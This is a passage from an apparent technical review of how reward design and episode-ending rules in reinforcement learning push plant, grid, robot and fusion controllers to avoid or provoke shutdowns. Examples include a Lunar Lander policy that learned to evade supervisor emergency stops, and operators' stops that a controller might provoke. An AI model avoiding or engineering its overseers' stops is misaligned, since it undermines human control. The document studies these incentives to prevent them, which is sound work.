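Pardo and colleagues tested the correction with PPO, a widely used training algorithm. They trained Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, in episodes of only 200 steps, and with the corrected target it learned to hop for at least a million steps. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) repeated the comparison with a different algorithm, TD3, and ten training runs for each robot. The correction helped most with Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the time limit more often than the others. The error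 therefore grows as a controller improves, because a controller that trips the plant within an hour never reaches a 48-hour limit, while a good one reaches it in every episode.

Some tasks do end at a fixed time, and for those Pardo and colleagues keep the termination but add the remaining time to the controller's inputs. In one example, the controller starts in a state that gives no reward. It can jump to a second state for a reward of 1, but then it loses 1 at every step and cannot return. With the remaining time as an input, it learns to wait and jump at the last step. Hopper, given the same input, similarly threw itself forward and fell as time ran out. A plant controller trained this way would have a reason to run the plant hard in the last hour of each episode, because a trip after the end would not reduce its reward.

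The Gymnasium library now reports termination and truncation as separate signals, as Towers and colleagues describe, so a training algorithm can set d to 1 only for terminations. By default, Gymnasium wraps each environment in a time limit that produces a truncation. Whoever writes the simulator still has to decide which states are terminal.

A commanded shutdown doesn't fit neatly into either of Gymnasium's categories, termination and truncation. It is easier to classify under the rule of Pardo and colleagues, who recommend bootstrapping after any ending that the environment did not cause. Under this rule, the shutdown is a truncation if the operator is outside the simulated environment, but a termination if the designer has modelled the operator as part of it.

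### An emergency stop that cost nothing

A controller's actions can cause an emergency stop, but they can't make a time limit arrive sooner. An appendix to *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* tests the termination flag's effect when an emergency stop carries no penalty.

The task was Lunar Lander, a Gymnasium environment in which a small spacecraft has to land using its engines. A score of 200 or more counts as success. The researchers first trained an expert policy normally, then trained weaker policies to imitate it. They wanted to improve a weak policy using only emergency stops. A program acted as the supervisor and ended the flight when the craft behaved unacceptably. In the normal version of the method, each stop gives a reward of −1 and every other step gives 0. The method also pulls the new policy's actions towards those of the original policy, so that it does not lose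 the ability to land.

For the test, the researchers set the added reward to zero everywhere, including at the stops, which should have left the policy unchanged. They marked each stop as a termination and resumed training. The policy was stopped less and less often and its success rate collapsed, because it had learned to avoid the stops at the expense of landing. The termination flag is the likely cause, since the researchers had earlier adjusted the training procedure until performance stayed stable with zero added reward.

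They attribute the result to the rewards that a policy loses when it is stopped. The added reward was zero, but the algorithm also scores each action for its closeness to the original policy and for randomness, which keeps the policy exploring. Termination cuts off all future scores of this kind.

This explanation depends on the two scores having unequal weights. With equal weights, which the paper's derivation requires, the scores combine into a cost that is zero as long as the policy doesn't change. A stop worth zero would then take nothing away, and the original policy would still be best. But the Lunar Lander runs used a setting that automatically adjusts the weight on randomness, so the weights could differ. Each further step could then bring a small net reward or a small net cost. It was probably a net reward, since the policy avoided the stops and a net cost should have made it seek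 them.

The paper's remedy is to treat the stop as a truncation. This changes the target from −e to −e + γV(s′), where e is 1 at a stop and 0 otherwise. With that target and the normal penalty of 1, the method landed successfully in 99% of trials, even when the stop came 64 steps late. Without the pull towards the original policy, success was 62% with immediate stops and 1% with stops that came 32 steps late. Those policies often avoided stops by staying away from the ground. Truncation removes the incentive created by the flag, but not an incentive that the designer puts into the reward.

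The experiment suggests that a plant controller may not be indifferent to being stopped, even if its reward includes neither a trip penalty nor a bonus for running. Terms added by the training algorithm also count as rewards, and they can be easy to miss when reviewing the simulator. However, the experiment covers only one small task and one algorithm, and a different balance of those terms could push a controller towards stops.

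The stop in Lunar Lander also resembles a commanded shutdown more than a trip. A supervisor ordered it while the craft could still fly, so it makes sense to estimate what the rest of the flight would have been worth, using any other flights that pass through similar states. After a trip, a plant has no further operation to value until someone restarts it.

Truncation cannot replace the data the program would have collected if a flight had not been stopped. When the researchers made the supervisor stop flights by mistake, at a rate that would interrupt 99% of successful flights, success fell to 61% because the policy rarely saw the later part of a flight. When the supervisor instead missed 99% of the moments at which it should have intervened, success was still 95%.

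### From a flag to a fraction

The flag treats a pressure 1 kPa over the limit in the same way as a burst vessel. *CaT*, the 2024 paper on walking robots, replaces d with a fraction δ that grows with the size of the violation. δ is the probability that all rewards end at this step, although the simulation itself carries on. The change takes only a few lines of code. The program multiplies the reward by 1 − δ and passes δ to the algorithm in place of d, so the target becomes

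y = (1 − δ)r + γ(1 − δ)V(s′) = (1 − δ)(r + γV(s′)).

Unlike the ordinary flag, δ reduces the reward for the current step as well as the future.

To calculate δ, the program divides each violation by a running average of the largest violations of that limit in recent training data. It caps the result at 1 and multiplies it by a maximum probability that the designer chooses for each limit. δ is the highest result across all limits. In *CaT*, the maximum probability is 1 for hard limits such as a collision of the robot's body, and rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training for soft limits such as joint torque.

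A designer might set a soft limit on reactor pressure below the trip limit. If the current pressure is 40 kPa above the soft limit, the largest recent excess is 100 kPa, and the maximum probability is 0.25, then δ is 0.1. With r = 1 and V(s′) = 100, the target falls from 100 to 90. This gives the controller a clear signal before the trip, and because reducing the excess raises the target, the controller can learn how to recover.

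That gradual signal mattered in the robot experiments, which had more than 60 limits. When any violation ended all future reward, the robot learned nothing and its total reward was 0. With graded termination, the total was 683 and the robot exceeded its torque limits 0.5% of the time. A competing method, which handles limits through a separate term in the training objective, reached 593 and exceeded the torque limits 8% of the time. These are averages over four simulated training runs on flat ground.

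A controller gains by violating a soft limit of this kind when the extra reward outweighs the reward it expects to lose. If r + γV(s′) is 100 and the violation has δ = 0.01, the extra reward must exceed 1.01. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) accept this consequence in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*. They trained a simulated four-legged robot with an arm, and it exceeded its speed limit 11.6% of the time. The limit was 0.25 metres a second and the farthest targets were 2.5 metres away, so to reach them in a ten-second episode without exceeding the limit, the robot had to move at the limit throughout.

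They also point out that δ depends only on the worst violation. If a plant is already well over its pressure limit, exceeding a temperature limit by a smaller relative amount adds no further penalty.

The scaling can also fail when a task has several phases. In *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated spacecraft to catch tumbling debris. Because the program measured each violation against the largest one in the whole task, a limit had almost no effect in the phase that needed the most precision. A plant simulator that covers both startup and steady operation could have the same problem. If startup produces excesses of 500 kPa, an excess of 10 kPa in steady operation gives a δ of only 0.005. The spacecraft team split each affected limit into a loose one that always applies and a tight one that applies only after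 contact, each with its own scale.

Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) give the method a more general theory in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They use the probability of continuing, 1 − δ. In their experiments it equals e^(−λc), where c is the sum of the current violations and λ sets how strict the limits are. The resulting target has the same form as in *CaT*.

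Their theory is also relevant to the lander experiment because it separates the task reward from the terms that keep a policy close to a reference policy. A loss of survival ends both in one version of their method, and only the task reward in the other. They show that in the first version, a constant that ordinary algorithms can ignore affects which policy is best.

Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, earlier studied stops ordered by an outside observer. They mention factory operators and data-centre cooling among the possible uses. The observer keeps a running total of costs that the controller cannot see, and the probability of a stop rises with the total along an S-shaped curve. The controller learns to predict this probability from past stops. It then multiplies the value of future rewards by the probability of not being stopped,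 but counts the current reward in full.

They tested this in a driving game, first with stops generated by a formula and then with stops generated by a model of five people's judgements. Using the learned probability gave average rewards of 8.7 and 8.3 respectively, compared with 5.9 and 7.4 for a fixed penalty per stop, and 5.3 and 4.9 for ordinary training without a penalty. When the researchers kept the cost estimates but no longer used the probability to discount future rewards, the averages fell to 6.9 and 5.9.

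The table compares the three methods. All of them assume that rewards are never negative.

| Method | What raises δ | Reward for the current step | Rewards assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CaT* | The worst present violation, relative to recent ones | Reduced by δ | 0 or more |
| Milosevic and colleagues | The sum of present violations | Reduced by δ | 0 up to a fixed maximum |
| Tennenholtz and colleagues | Costs accumulated over time | Counted in full | 0 to 1 |

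Tennenholtz and colleagues write that avoiding termination and maximising reward are aligned, because a longer run allows the controller to collect more reward. This holds only under the assumption in the last column. If the reward for every step were negative, the same controller would learn what made the operator stop the plant and would gain by provoking a stop.

### Why penalties shrink

Let a plant's reward be r = p − q, where p is the income from the product and q is a penalty, for example for energy use. Graded termination turns this into

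(1 − δ)r = (1 − δ)p − (1 − δ)q.

The factor 1 − δ reduces the penalty by the same proportion as the income. If the income is 3 and the penalty is 5, the reward is −2. A violation with δ = 0.25 reduces the income to 2.25 and the penalty to 3.75, so the reward rises to −1.5. With δ = 1, the reward rises to 0.

A violation reduces the weight on future value as well as on the immediate reward, changing the full target by −δ(r + γV(s′)). It therefore lowers the target when r + γV(s′) is positive and raises it when that sum is negative. Tripping follows the same rule, but here the change scales with δ, and the rule applies to limits that the plant can exceed without stopping.

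The effect is most extreme when the reward consists only of penalties. If a plant receives −1 at every step and γ = 0.99, running within the limits forever gives a return of −100. If the controller keeps the pressure above a soft limit with δ = 0.25 at every step, the return is −0.75/(1 − 0.99 · 0.75), or about −2.9. The simulation doesn't end at the violation, so the controller can stay above the limit indefinitely and avoid almost all of the penalty. The Tennessee Eastman reward of Abbas and colleagues is never positive, so combining it unchanged with this method would create the same incentive.

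In the lunar paper, Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues argue that individual penalties create an incentive to violate the limits, which defeats the limits' purpose. Robot designers commonly penalise high power and abrupt movements. Power rises with joint torque and speed, which the limits restrict. A robot that breaks a torque limit therefore tends to use more power just when the penalty for power shrinks. If the limit is a hard one, δ is 1 and the penalty disappears, however much power the robot uses.

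The algebra is correct for the penalty alone, but the controller responds to the whole return. If r + γV(s′) is 100, a violation with δ = 0.25 lowers it by 25. If that total includes a penalty of 5, the violation shrinks the penalty by 1.25, which the 25 already takes into account. For a controller that is doing well, the shrinking penalty slightly reduces the loss from a violation, but the violation still lowers the return. The danger is greater early in training or during a long upset, when the total may be negative, in which case a violation would raise it.

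They solve this by making every reward term zero or positive. They replace the penalty for a quantity ψ, such as power, with a reward of e^(−ψ/μ), where μ sets the scale. This reward is 1 when ψ is zero and approaches 0 as ψ grows. A violation can then only reduce the return. Under hard limits, though, the robot is still indifferent. When δ is 1, it loses the reward for low power along with every other reward, so it has no reason to limit its power at that step.

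Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues list the rule among three elements of their reward design that "proved consequential", but they did not test it by ablation (removing one element and training again). They trained three policies for comparison, one without the speed limit, one without the limit on how far the leg joints could move from their normal position, and one without any soft limits. None replaced the positive terms with ordinary penalties, so only the algebra supports using positive rewards. The comparisons do show that the limits work. Without any soft limits, for example, the robot exceeded its knee torque limit 13.9% of the time instead of 0.006%.

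Other designers keep rewards positive by adding a constant. *CaT* assumes positive rewards and describes this as no real restriction for any reward with a lower bound. *SoloParkour* (2024), a later project that uses the same method, adds a survival bonus of 0.5 at each step and sets any total that is still negative to zero. As a side effect, further penalties make no difference once the total reaches zero.

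Adding a constant to the reward also changes the controller's objective. Milosevic and colleagues prove that it adds a term proportional to the probability of survival, because the controller receives the constant only while its rewards continue. This helped when they trained a simulated human body with 90 muscles on a reward of 1 minus effort. The 1 was enough of an incentive to keep the body within its limits that they didn't need to adjust a separate weight for survival.

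Positive rewards for restraint have a similar effect. The lunar robot can earn at most 1.15 a second for low power and smooth movement, out of a maximum of 6.55 for all terms. A robot that stood motionless could collect that 1.15 without attempting its task.

Whether this matters depends on the size of the bonus. Reda and colleagues trained Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot, with survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step, then compared the results without counting the bonus. A bonus of 1 worked best. With no bonus the robot tended to fall forward, and with a bonus of 5 it balanced without taking a step. The equivalent in a plant would be running at the lowest load the process allows, which would keep it far from every limit but leave little product to sell.

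## What existing plant simulators reward and when they end an episode

Whether a simulator gives its controller a reason to avoid trips or to cause them depends on the reward for each step the plant runs, the rule that ends an episode, the trip payoff and the discount factor γ. Researchers who publish a plant controller usually report the reward and the ending rule but often omit the trip payoff or γ. Nearly all the designs they describe fully enough to check give the controller a reason to keep running.

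### How a grid simulator ends an episode

Grid2Op is an open-source simulator of electricity grids from RTE, which operates the French transmission network. RTE launched a competition for grid controllers in 2019 and has used Grid2Op as its platform since the second round. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) surveys 22 controllers from the competition and related research.

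The simulated grid consists of substations joined by power lines, and each step represents five minutes. The controller mainly changes how the lines connect inside a substation. This moves power away from overloaded lines at almost no cost, whereas changing a power station's output is expensive.

A line that stays above its thermal limit for about three steps disconnects automatically, and the controller can't reconnect it for the next ten steps. The power it carried moves to other lines and may overload them in turn. The disconnection is a trip of a single unit, but it doesn't end the episode. The simulator continues and calculates the consequences, so the controller can learn from experience how much harm losing a line does.

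Because the simulator includes what happens after a trip, switching off a unit on purpose can be worthwhile. A controller that disconnects an overloaded line early may avoid the ten-step wait. One competition entry had a fixed rule for doing this, and van der Sar and colleagues tested a similar one. Their trained controllers used the rule only about once in 100 episodes, even when a simulated opponent was attacking the lines, and the rule made no clear difference.

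In Grid2Op, an episode ends early when any consumer or generator loses its connection to the grid, so the simulator treats the loss of one consumer the same as a total blackout. Grid operators sometimes deliberately cut off some consumers to save the rest of the grid. A controller trained in Grid2Op cannot learn when that is the better choice, because the episode ends in either case.

Grid2Op also has a limited form of commanded shutdown. Some of its grids include planned maintenance, which takes single lines out of service on a schedule. If the controller tries to reconnect one of these lines during maintenance, the simulator classifies the action as illegal and doesn't carry it out. Several competition entries gave a negative reward for illegal actions.

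### Grid rewards and the fear of an early crash

In *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control*, Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero (2025) warn about termination bias, though they don't use the term. They argue that the reward should be positive at most steps and never very negative, because otherwise the controller might learn to crash the grid early in the episode to stop negative rewards from accumulating. They didn't test this by training a controller on negative rewards.

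Their own reward is zero for an illegal or faulty action. For other actions, it is

(MaxLoss − Loss) / MaxLoss,

where MaxLoss is the value of all the power generated and Loss is the value of the power that doesn't reach consumers. Both contain the same electricity price, which cancels out. The reward is therefore simply consumption divided by generation, or 0.97 if the grid loses 3% of its power.

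The paper gives neither γ nor a separate reward for a blackout. If γ is 0.99 and a blackout is worth zero, a grid that always loses 3% of its power has a continuation value of 97. Reducing the losses to 2% would raise that value only to 98. The reward's stated aim is to reduce losses, but in practice it is close to a constant bonus for each step without a blackout.

The controllers learned to keep the grid running. On a small grid with five substations, a controller that did nothing completed 3 of 20 week-long scenarios. The best of the trained controllers learned to complete all 20, including two it had not trained on, after little more than 100,000 training steps on average.

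SMAAC, the winner of one of the 2020 competitions, used the same ratio of consumption to generation but subtracted 0.9 from it. With losses of 3%, its reward is 0.07 per step, which gives a continuation value of 7 at γ = 0.99. A blackout also adds a reward of −1, so the controller loses 8 instead of the 97 it would lose under the other design. Reducing losses by one percentage point still adds 1 to the continuation value, so SMAAC's reward gives efficiency about twelve times as much weight relative to survival.

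The offset could also give the controller a reason to seek a blackout. If losses stayed above 11%, the reward would be below −0.01 per step and the continuation value below −1, so a blackout would give a higher return than continuing. Transmission grids normally lose only a few percent of their power, so this is unlikely to matter.

*Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (Pan, Lee and colleagues, 2021) instead sets the offset to C, the cost of a step during a blackout, which is much higher than the cost of a step in normal operation. The reward is C − c in normal operation and 0 in a blackout, where c is the operating cost of the step, including energy losses and changes to power stations' output.

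This choice makes zero the correct value for a blackout. Suppose an episode would last T steps and a blackout happens after k steps. The total cost is the sum of c over the first k steps, plus C for each of the remaining T − k steps. Subtracting this total from TC gives the sum of C − c over the first k steps, which is the return that Pan and colleagues maximise. TC is the same for every policy, so the policy with the highest return also has the lowest total cost. The result also holds with discounting, although their objective is undiscounted.

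Under the argument's assumption that a blackout lasts until the end of the episode and costs the same at every step, the incentive to keep running matches the real saving. The competition's scoring works similarly. As Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues describe it, a controller that causes a blackout is penalized for the unserved demand at every remaining step.

Other entries have added to the survival incentive in less obvious ways. The winner of the 2023 competition gave its controller a bonus of 4 for each step on which it did nothing, while the rest of the reward was at most 2 per step. The bonus favors inaction, but it also makes longer episodes much more valuable, because the controller can collect it at any step while the grid is running.

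Some simulators use rewards that are always negative. In powerzoojax, another grid simulator, the reward for scheduling power stations is minus the cost of generation, and safety violations are recorded separately. Adding an early ending to such a task without a penalty would give the controller a reason to reach it, because generation always costs money.

### What the grid experiment tested

Van der Sar and colleagues trained controllers with six reward functions on a grid with 14 substations. They used PPO with γ = 0.99 and ran training five times for each reward. They found that the choice of reward made little difference. Without an opponent, the controllers survived between 84% and 89% of the steps on average, compared with 21% for a controller that did nothing.

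The six rewards were:

- A margin reward between 0 and 1, which is higher when lines are further below their limits, with −0.5 at a blackout.
- The same margin reward with −300 at a blackout and a bonus of 500 for completing the episode.
- A constant 1 for each step, with 0 at a blackout.
- SMAAC's reward, which is positive while losses stay below 10%, with −1 at a blackout.
- The reward of an entry called AlphaZero, which is between 0 and 1 and has no separate blackout payoff.
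- The reward of an entry called Binbinchen, which is at most 2, with −300 at a blackout and 500 for completing the episode.

Binbinchen's reward turns negative when a line is overloaded. If the busiest line is at 120% of its limit, for example, the reward is −0.4. The blackout penalty of 300 is large enough to prevent termination bias, because at γ = 0.99 a blackout would give a higher return only if the reward would otherwise stay below −3 per step. That would require a line to stay above 250% of its limit, and the simulator would disconnect it long before then.

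All six rewards are therefore positive in normal operation, so they all give the controller a reason to keep the episode going. Because the experiment never varied the reward's sign, the similar survival times aren't evidence that the sign has no effect. A proper test would include a reward that is negative in normal operation, such as the margin reward minus 1, with nothing added at a blackout.

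The constant-reward result is evidence that survival bias works in a grid simulator. This reward does not depend on line loads or energy losses and changes only in a blackout. Controllers trained with it still survived 88% of the steps, about as many as those trained with the more detailed rewards. The simulated one-legged robot that learned to stay upright from a constant reward had shown the same effect.

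The completion bonus probably had little influence on the controller's actions until the last two days of an episode. A full episode lasted about 8,000 steps, or four weeks. If discounting applies to every five-minute step, a bonus of 500 is worth less than 1 until about 620 steps before the end.

The differences were larger when the researchers trained the controllers against an opponent that disconnected lines, then tested them without it. Average survival was lower with larger blackout penalties. It was 74% and 69% for the two rewards with no penalty, 58% and 57% for those with penalties of 0.5 and 1, and 46% and 45% for the two with a penalty of 300.

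This fits the earlier finding by Thomas and colleagues that large penalties slow learning. Van der Sar and colleagues also note that the controller with Binbinchen's reward still seemed to be improving when training stopped. But the six rewards differ in other ways, and each average covers only five training runs. The pattern disappeared when the test included the opponent, and controllers trained with each of the six rewards survived only 5% to 6% of the steps.

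### A reactor with a penalty of 100,000

Process engineers more often start from a cost function, which makes the trip payoff much more important. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)*, Braniff and Tian (2025) simulate a reactor based on a real accident. Sodium reacts with an organic compound in a solvent, and the controller adjusts the cooling. At about 480 K, a second reaction, between the sodium and the solvent, becomes significant and gives off so much heat that the temperature can run away.

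The controller must bring the reactor to a steady state only 5 K below this limit. At each step it receives a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from the steady state, plus a small penalty for adjusting the cooling. If the temperature exceeds 480 K, the episode ends and the program adds a penalty of 100,000. Without this added penalty, the controller could overheat the reactor to end the step penalties early, a risk in any design with only negative rewards.

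Whether the penalty of 100,000 exceeds the minimum derived earlier, |r|/(1−γ), depends on γ, which the paper doesn't state. The paper's control problem allows temperatures down to 70 K below the steady state and multiplies the squared temperature error by 0.1. The highest cost per step is therefore about 0.1 · 70² = 490, since the other terms add less than 2. At that cost, the minimum penalty would be about 49,000 with γ = 0.99, roughly half the penalty used. With γ above about 0.995, 100,000 would be too small.

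The worst case, a reactor that stays 70 K too cold forever, is far from what happened in the tests. The controller lost at most 2,814 in total in any test episode without a violation. The penalty is about 35 times as large, so it should easily outweigh the losses from continuing in episodes like these.

A delay between the bad decision and the violation would weaken the penalty. With γ = 0.99, discounting reduces the penalty from 100,000 to just over 49,000 after 70 steps, the longest delay at which it is still large enough in the worst case. If the controller loses at most 2,814 by continuing, as in the tests, the delay can be as long as 355 steps.

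The training algorithm printed in the paper has no termination flag. If the program follows it, the estimated future cost still counts after a stop, so the controller would have no reason to overheat the reactor even without a penalty. If the program adds a flag, that future cost no longer counts, and the penalty is needed to keep the controller from overheating the reactor to end the episode. The design discourages violations in both cases.

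Braniff and Tian compared a standard algorithm, DDPG, with their own version, which starts from a controller already optimised for a simplified model of the reactor. They ran DDPG twice, once from a good starting policy and once from a poor one. During 50 training episodes, the good policy exceeded the 480 K limit once and the poor one nine times. The poor policy had exceeded the limit in three of ten test episodes before training, and in none afterwards. It ended with a slightly lower average cost than the good policy, and they suggest that its many violations may have helped it learn.

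Their own version never exceeded the limit in training, so the penalty never appeared in its training data. It avoided overheating because its starting policy already did so. The DDPG runs are better evidence that the penalty works, but there were only two, and both included the penalty, so there was no DDPG run without it for comparison.

### Simulators that leave the ending to the user

*PC-Gym* also uses a reward that is never positive. In its standard reactor task, the reward is minus the squared difference between a concentration and its target. The program scales the concentration so that an error spanning its whole permitted range gives a reward of −1. Every episode lasts 60 steps, or 25 simulated minutes, whatever the controller does, so the negative reward gives it no reason to try to end the episode early.

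Users of the pc-gym library can add a safety limit. The *Constraints* section of its user guide gives the example of keeping the temperature between 319 K and 331 K. One setting ends the episode when the controller violates the limit, and another subtracts a penalty from the reward. Users can turn on either, both or neither.

If the simulator only penalizes a violation, the return falls but the controller still has to complete the episode. Ending the episode early without that penalty creates termination bias, because the reward is negative and the controller can get a higher return by stopping sooner.

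With both settings on, the result depends on the size of the penalty. The controllers in the standard tests use the default settings of Stable Baselines3, a common training library, which set γ to 0.99. A reward of −1 at each of 60 steps then adds up to about −45. A penalty above 45 is therefore large enough if the violation happens immediately and the time limit counts as a termination. If the limit counts as a truncation, the penalty must be at least 100, as for a plant that runs indefinitely.

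gym_electric_motor, a simulator of electric drives, separates a near-violation from a full one. Each limit returns a number between 0 and 1. Values between the two mark an undesirable zone in which the episode continues, and only a value of 1 ends it. The graded scale resembles the fraction δ in the work on walking robots, but here a partial violation doesn't cut off any future reward by itself. Whether the controller gains from a full violation again depends on the reward that the user combines with it.

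### Starting a fusion plasma

A tokamak is a fusion device that uses magnetic coils to hold plasma, a hot, electrically charged gas, in a ring. In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for the startup of EAST, a tokamak in China. The controller runs only in a simulator, where it helps engineers plan experiments.

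Each episode begins with a small plasma touching the inner wall. The controller has to raise the plasma current from about 41 kA to a target between 200 and 350 kA, enlarge the plasma and then detach it from the wall. Physicists call the plasma "limited" while it touches the wall and "diverted" once magnetic fields alone determine its edge. The controller acts every millisecond for up to 1,200 steps.

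The reward combines scores between 0 and 1 for the current, density, shape and other quantities. It depends mainly on the worst score, so the controller cannot make up for a badly shaped plasma with an accurate current. Once the plasma is diverted, the controller receives an extra 1 at every step, so the reward is between 0 and 1 in the limited phase and between 1 and 2 in the diverted phase.

The episode ends early if the simulated plasma collapses or meets any of ten other conditions. Some correspond to physical problems, such as a plasma that becomes too small or touches the wrong part of the wall. Others are there to train the controller. For example, an episode ends if the current is more than 50 kA from its target, although a real plasma might well continue. An episode also ends if the currents in the central coils drift too far apart, because the designers wanted the controller to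 use these coils only for the plasma current.

The controller has a reason to avoid these conditions because the reward is always positive. A current error of 50 kA still gives a score of 0.5 for the current, so even a controller close to termination would lose further reward if the episode ended.

Reaching the time limit truncates the episode without a penalty. The paper mentions this as an exception, which suggests that the other endings do carry a penalty, but it doesn't give the size. The discount factor is 0.99, so the controller's effective horizon is about 100 milliseconds.

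Adishchev and colleagues point out that a controller is "rewarded comfortably" for holding the plasma against the wall, even if it never tries to detach it. Suppose that holding the plasma there earns 0.8 per step and is worth 80 in total. If a detached plasma also earned 0.8 per step, and a failed attempt to detach it ended the episode with no reward, trying could never increase the expected reward, and the controller would do best to stay in the easy early phase. Survival bias can therefore stop a controller from completing a task that includes a risky step.

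The extra reward for the diverted phase changes this. With scores of the same quality, the diverted plasma now earns 1.8 per step, or 180 in total. An attempt has the higher expected return if it succeeds more than 44% of the time, since 0.44 · 180 is about 80. A termination penalty would raise this threshold, for example to about 57% with a penalty of 50.

In the three test runs that the paper describes in detail, the plasma became diverted after about 200 steps. At the start of an episode, a discount factor of γ = 0.99 therefore reduces the extra reward to about 13% of its value. The paper accordingly describes finding the transition as a problem of exploration as well as control.

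The extra reward also means that the controller can gain from a transition to a diverted plasma that fails well before the end of the 1.2-second episode. Without a termination penalty, a diverted plasma earning 1.8 per step has to last only 59 milliseconds before the episode ends to be worth as much as a limited plasma held forever at 0.8 per step. With a penalty of 50, it has to last about 83 milliseconds. Similarly, in the comparison of gentle and hard running, a controller with only positive rewards still preferred the riskier option.

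The test results are consistent with such an incentive. In 1,024 simulated startups with different targets, the controller formed a diverted plasma in 86% of cases but held it until the end in only 58%. For targets above 300 kA, the figures were 59% and 28%. The researchers' explanation is that many of the high-current targets are probably impossible to reach without extra heating. The tests can't distinguish between the two explanations because the researchers didn't report results for a different bonus or a different γ.

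As a side effect of the bonus, almost every version of the controller they trained stretched the plasma much faster around the transition than its targets required. They had expected the bonus to make the controller allow short deviations from the targets. They also argue that the unusual shape may make the transition smoother and more stable.

### Comparing the incentives

The table shows costs as negative rewards. For the rewards in the grid survey, it lists the values of γ used in the survey's own tests. "Lost connection" means that a consumer or generator is no longer connected to the grid.

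| Design | Reward per running step | What ends the episode early | Trip payoff | γ | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Pan and colleagues | Above 0 in normal operation | Blackout | 0 | None | Keep running |
| Grid, Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues | 0 to 1 | Blackout or unmet demand | Not stated | Not stated | Keep running |
| Grid survey, margin reward | 0 to 1 | Lost connection | −0.5 (−300 in one version) | 0.99 | Keep running |
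| Grid survey, constant reward | 1 | Lost connection | 0 | 0.99 | Keep running |
| Grid survey, SMAAC | Up to 0.1 | Lost connection | −1 | 0.99 | Keep running unless losses stay above 11% |
| Grid survey, AlphaZero | 0 to 1 | Lost connection | None listed | 0.99 | Keep running |
| Grid survey, Binbinchen | Up to 2, negative in overloads | Lost connection | −300 | 0.99 | Keep running |
| Reactor, Braniff and Tian | About −490 to 0 | Temperature above 480 K | −100,000 | Not stated | Keep running, in the worst case only if γ is below about 0.995 |
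| Reactor, *PC-Gym*, standard task | −1 to 0 | Nothing | None | 0.99 | None |
| Reactor, *PC-Gym*, early ending without penalty | −1 to 0 | Violated limit | 0 | 0.99 | Trip |
| Fusion, Adishchev and colleagues | 0 to 2 | Plasma collapse or any of ten other conditions | Not stated | 0.99 | Keep running |

Only one design in the table gives a controller a clear incentive to trip, and a *PC-Gym* user would have to choose that combination of settings. This doesn't show that termination bias is rare in practice, because a controller that learns to crash its plant fails obviously, and its designer would probably correct the reward before publishing. Survival bias produces long episodes, which look like success, so a designer has much less reason to notice or remove it.

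The designers' intentions also differ. Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues made their reward mostly positive because they feared an early crash. Pan and colleagues derived a positive reward from the real cost of a blackout, and Adishchev and colleagues ended episodes early to influence how the controller uses the coils. In all three cases, the incentive to keep running serves the designers' aim of preventing blackouts or plasma collapses.

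## Ways to remove the effect from a simulator

The effect arises because the learning algorithm assigns zero value to everything after a trip. A designer can replace that zero with a simulated outage, a fixed reward for each time step the plant is stopped, or an estimate of what the plant would have earned. Other remedies change what the controller maximises. Making all rewards positive prevents termination bias, where the controller seeks shutdown, but not survival bias, where it avoids shutdown.

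### Simulating the outage and restart

The most direct remedy is to continue the simulation after a trip. The plant stands idle, restarts and runs again, and the algorithm counts the rewards from all these steps. Episodes end only at a time limit, which the program treats as a truncation.

In the earlier example, gentle running earned 1 a step and never tripped the plant, while hard running earned 1.5 a step and tripped it with probability 0.01. Suppose that each trip now costs K and the plant resumes at once. With γ = 0.99, the value of hard running satisfies V = 1.5 − 0.01K + 0.99V, which gives

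V = (1.5 − 0.01K)/0.01 = 150 − K.

Gentle running is still worth 100, so it is the better choice when K exceeds 50. If the designer subtracts 2 from every reward, gentle running is worth −100 and hard running −50 − K, so the threshold is still 50. When a trip ended the episode, the same subtraction made the controller switch to hard running, because the controller lost its continuation value at a trip, and that value changes with every offset. Here it loses K instead, which the designer sets.

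A real outage also takes time. Suppose it lasts 100 steps, or an hour at 36 seconds a step, and a stopped plant earns 0. The table shows what happens if the designer then subtracts 2 from the reward, with no other penalty for a trip.

| Steps to which the offset of −2 applies | Gentle running | Hard running |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 92 |
| Running steps only | −100 | −31 |
| Running and outage steps | −100 | −108 |

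If the offset applies only to running steps, the controller avoids negative rewards during the outage, so it prefers to run the plant hard. If the offset applies to every step, both values fall by 200 and the controller keeps the preference it had without the offset.

Schenke and Wallscheid assume that on a real system a simple, low-performance controller brings the plant back to its starting state. A simulator can also use such a controller and count the restart steps as part of the outage. If the simulator has no equations for a stopped plant, it can skip the L steps of the outage. The program then adds the discounted outage rewards to the learning target and multiplies the value of the restarted plant by γ^(L+1) instead of γ.

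This remedy is limited when outages are long. A one-day outage lasts 2,400 steps, and with γ = 0.99 the rewards after it are discounted to practically nothing. If the stopped plant earns 0 a step, the tripped state is therefore worth practically 0, as it was under termination. But that value now comes from an explicit reward for standing idle, so a constant added to every step's reward also applies during the outage.

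The best measurements come from simulated robots. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, trained five robots with four algorithms, ten times each. A robot that fell or flipped over received a penalty of 10 and restarted from its initial position, and the algorithm counted the rewards after the reset. For comparison, they trained the same robots to maximise reward only up to the reset.

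Counting later rewards raised average reward in 16 of the 20 combinations and increased resets in 13. For example, Humanoid, a two-legged robot trained with the SAC algorithm, earned 8.0 a step with 164 resets in 10,000 steps when training counted later rewards. It earned 6.2 a step with about one reset when training ignored everything after a fall. Ending the episode had made the robot far more cautious than the reset penalty of 10 justified.

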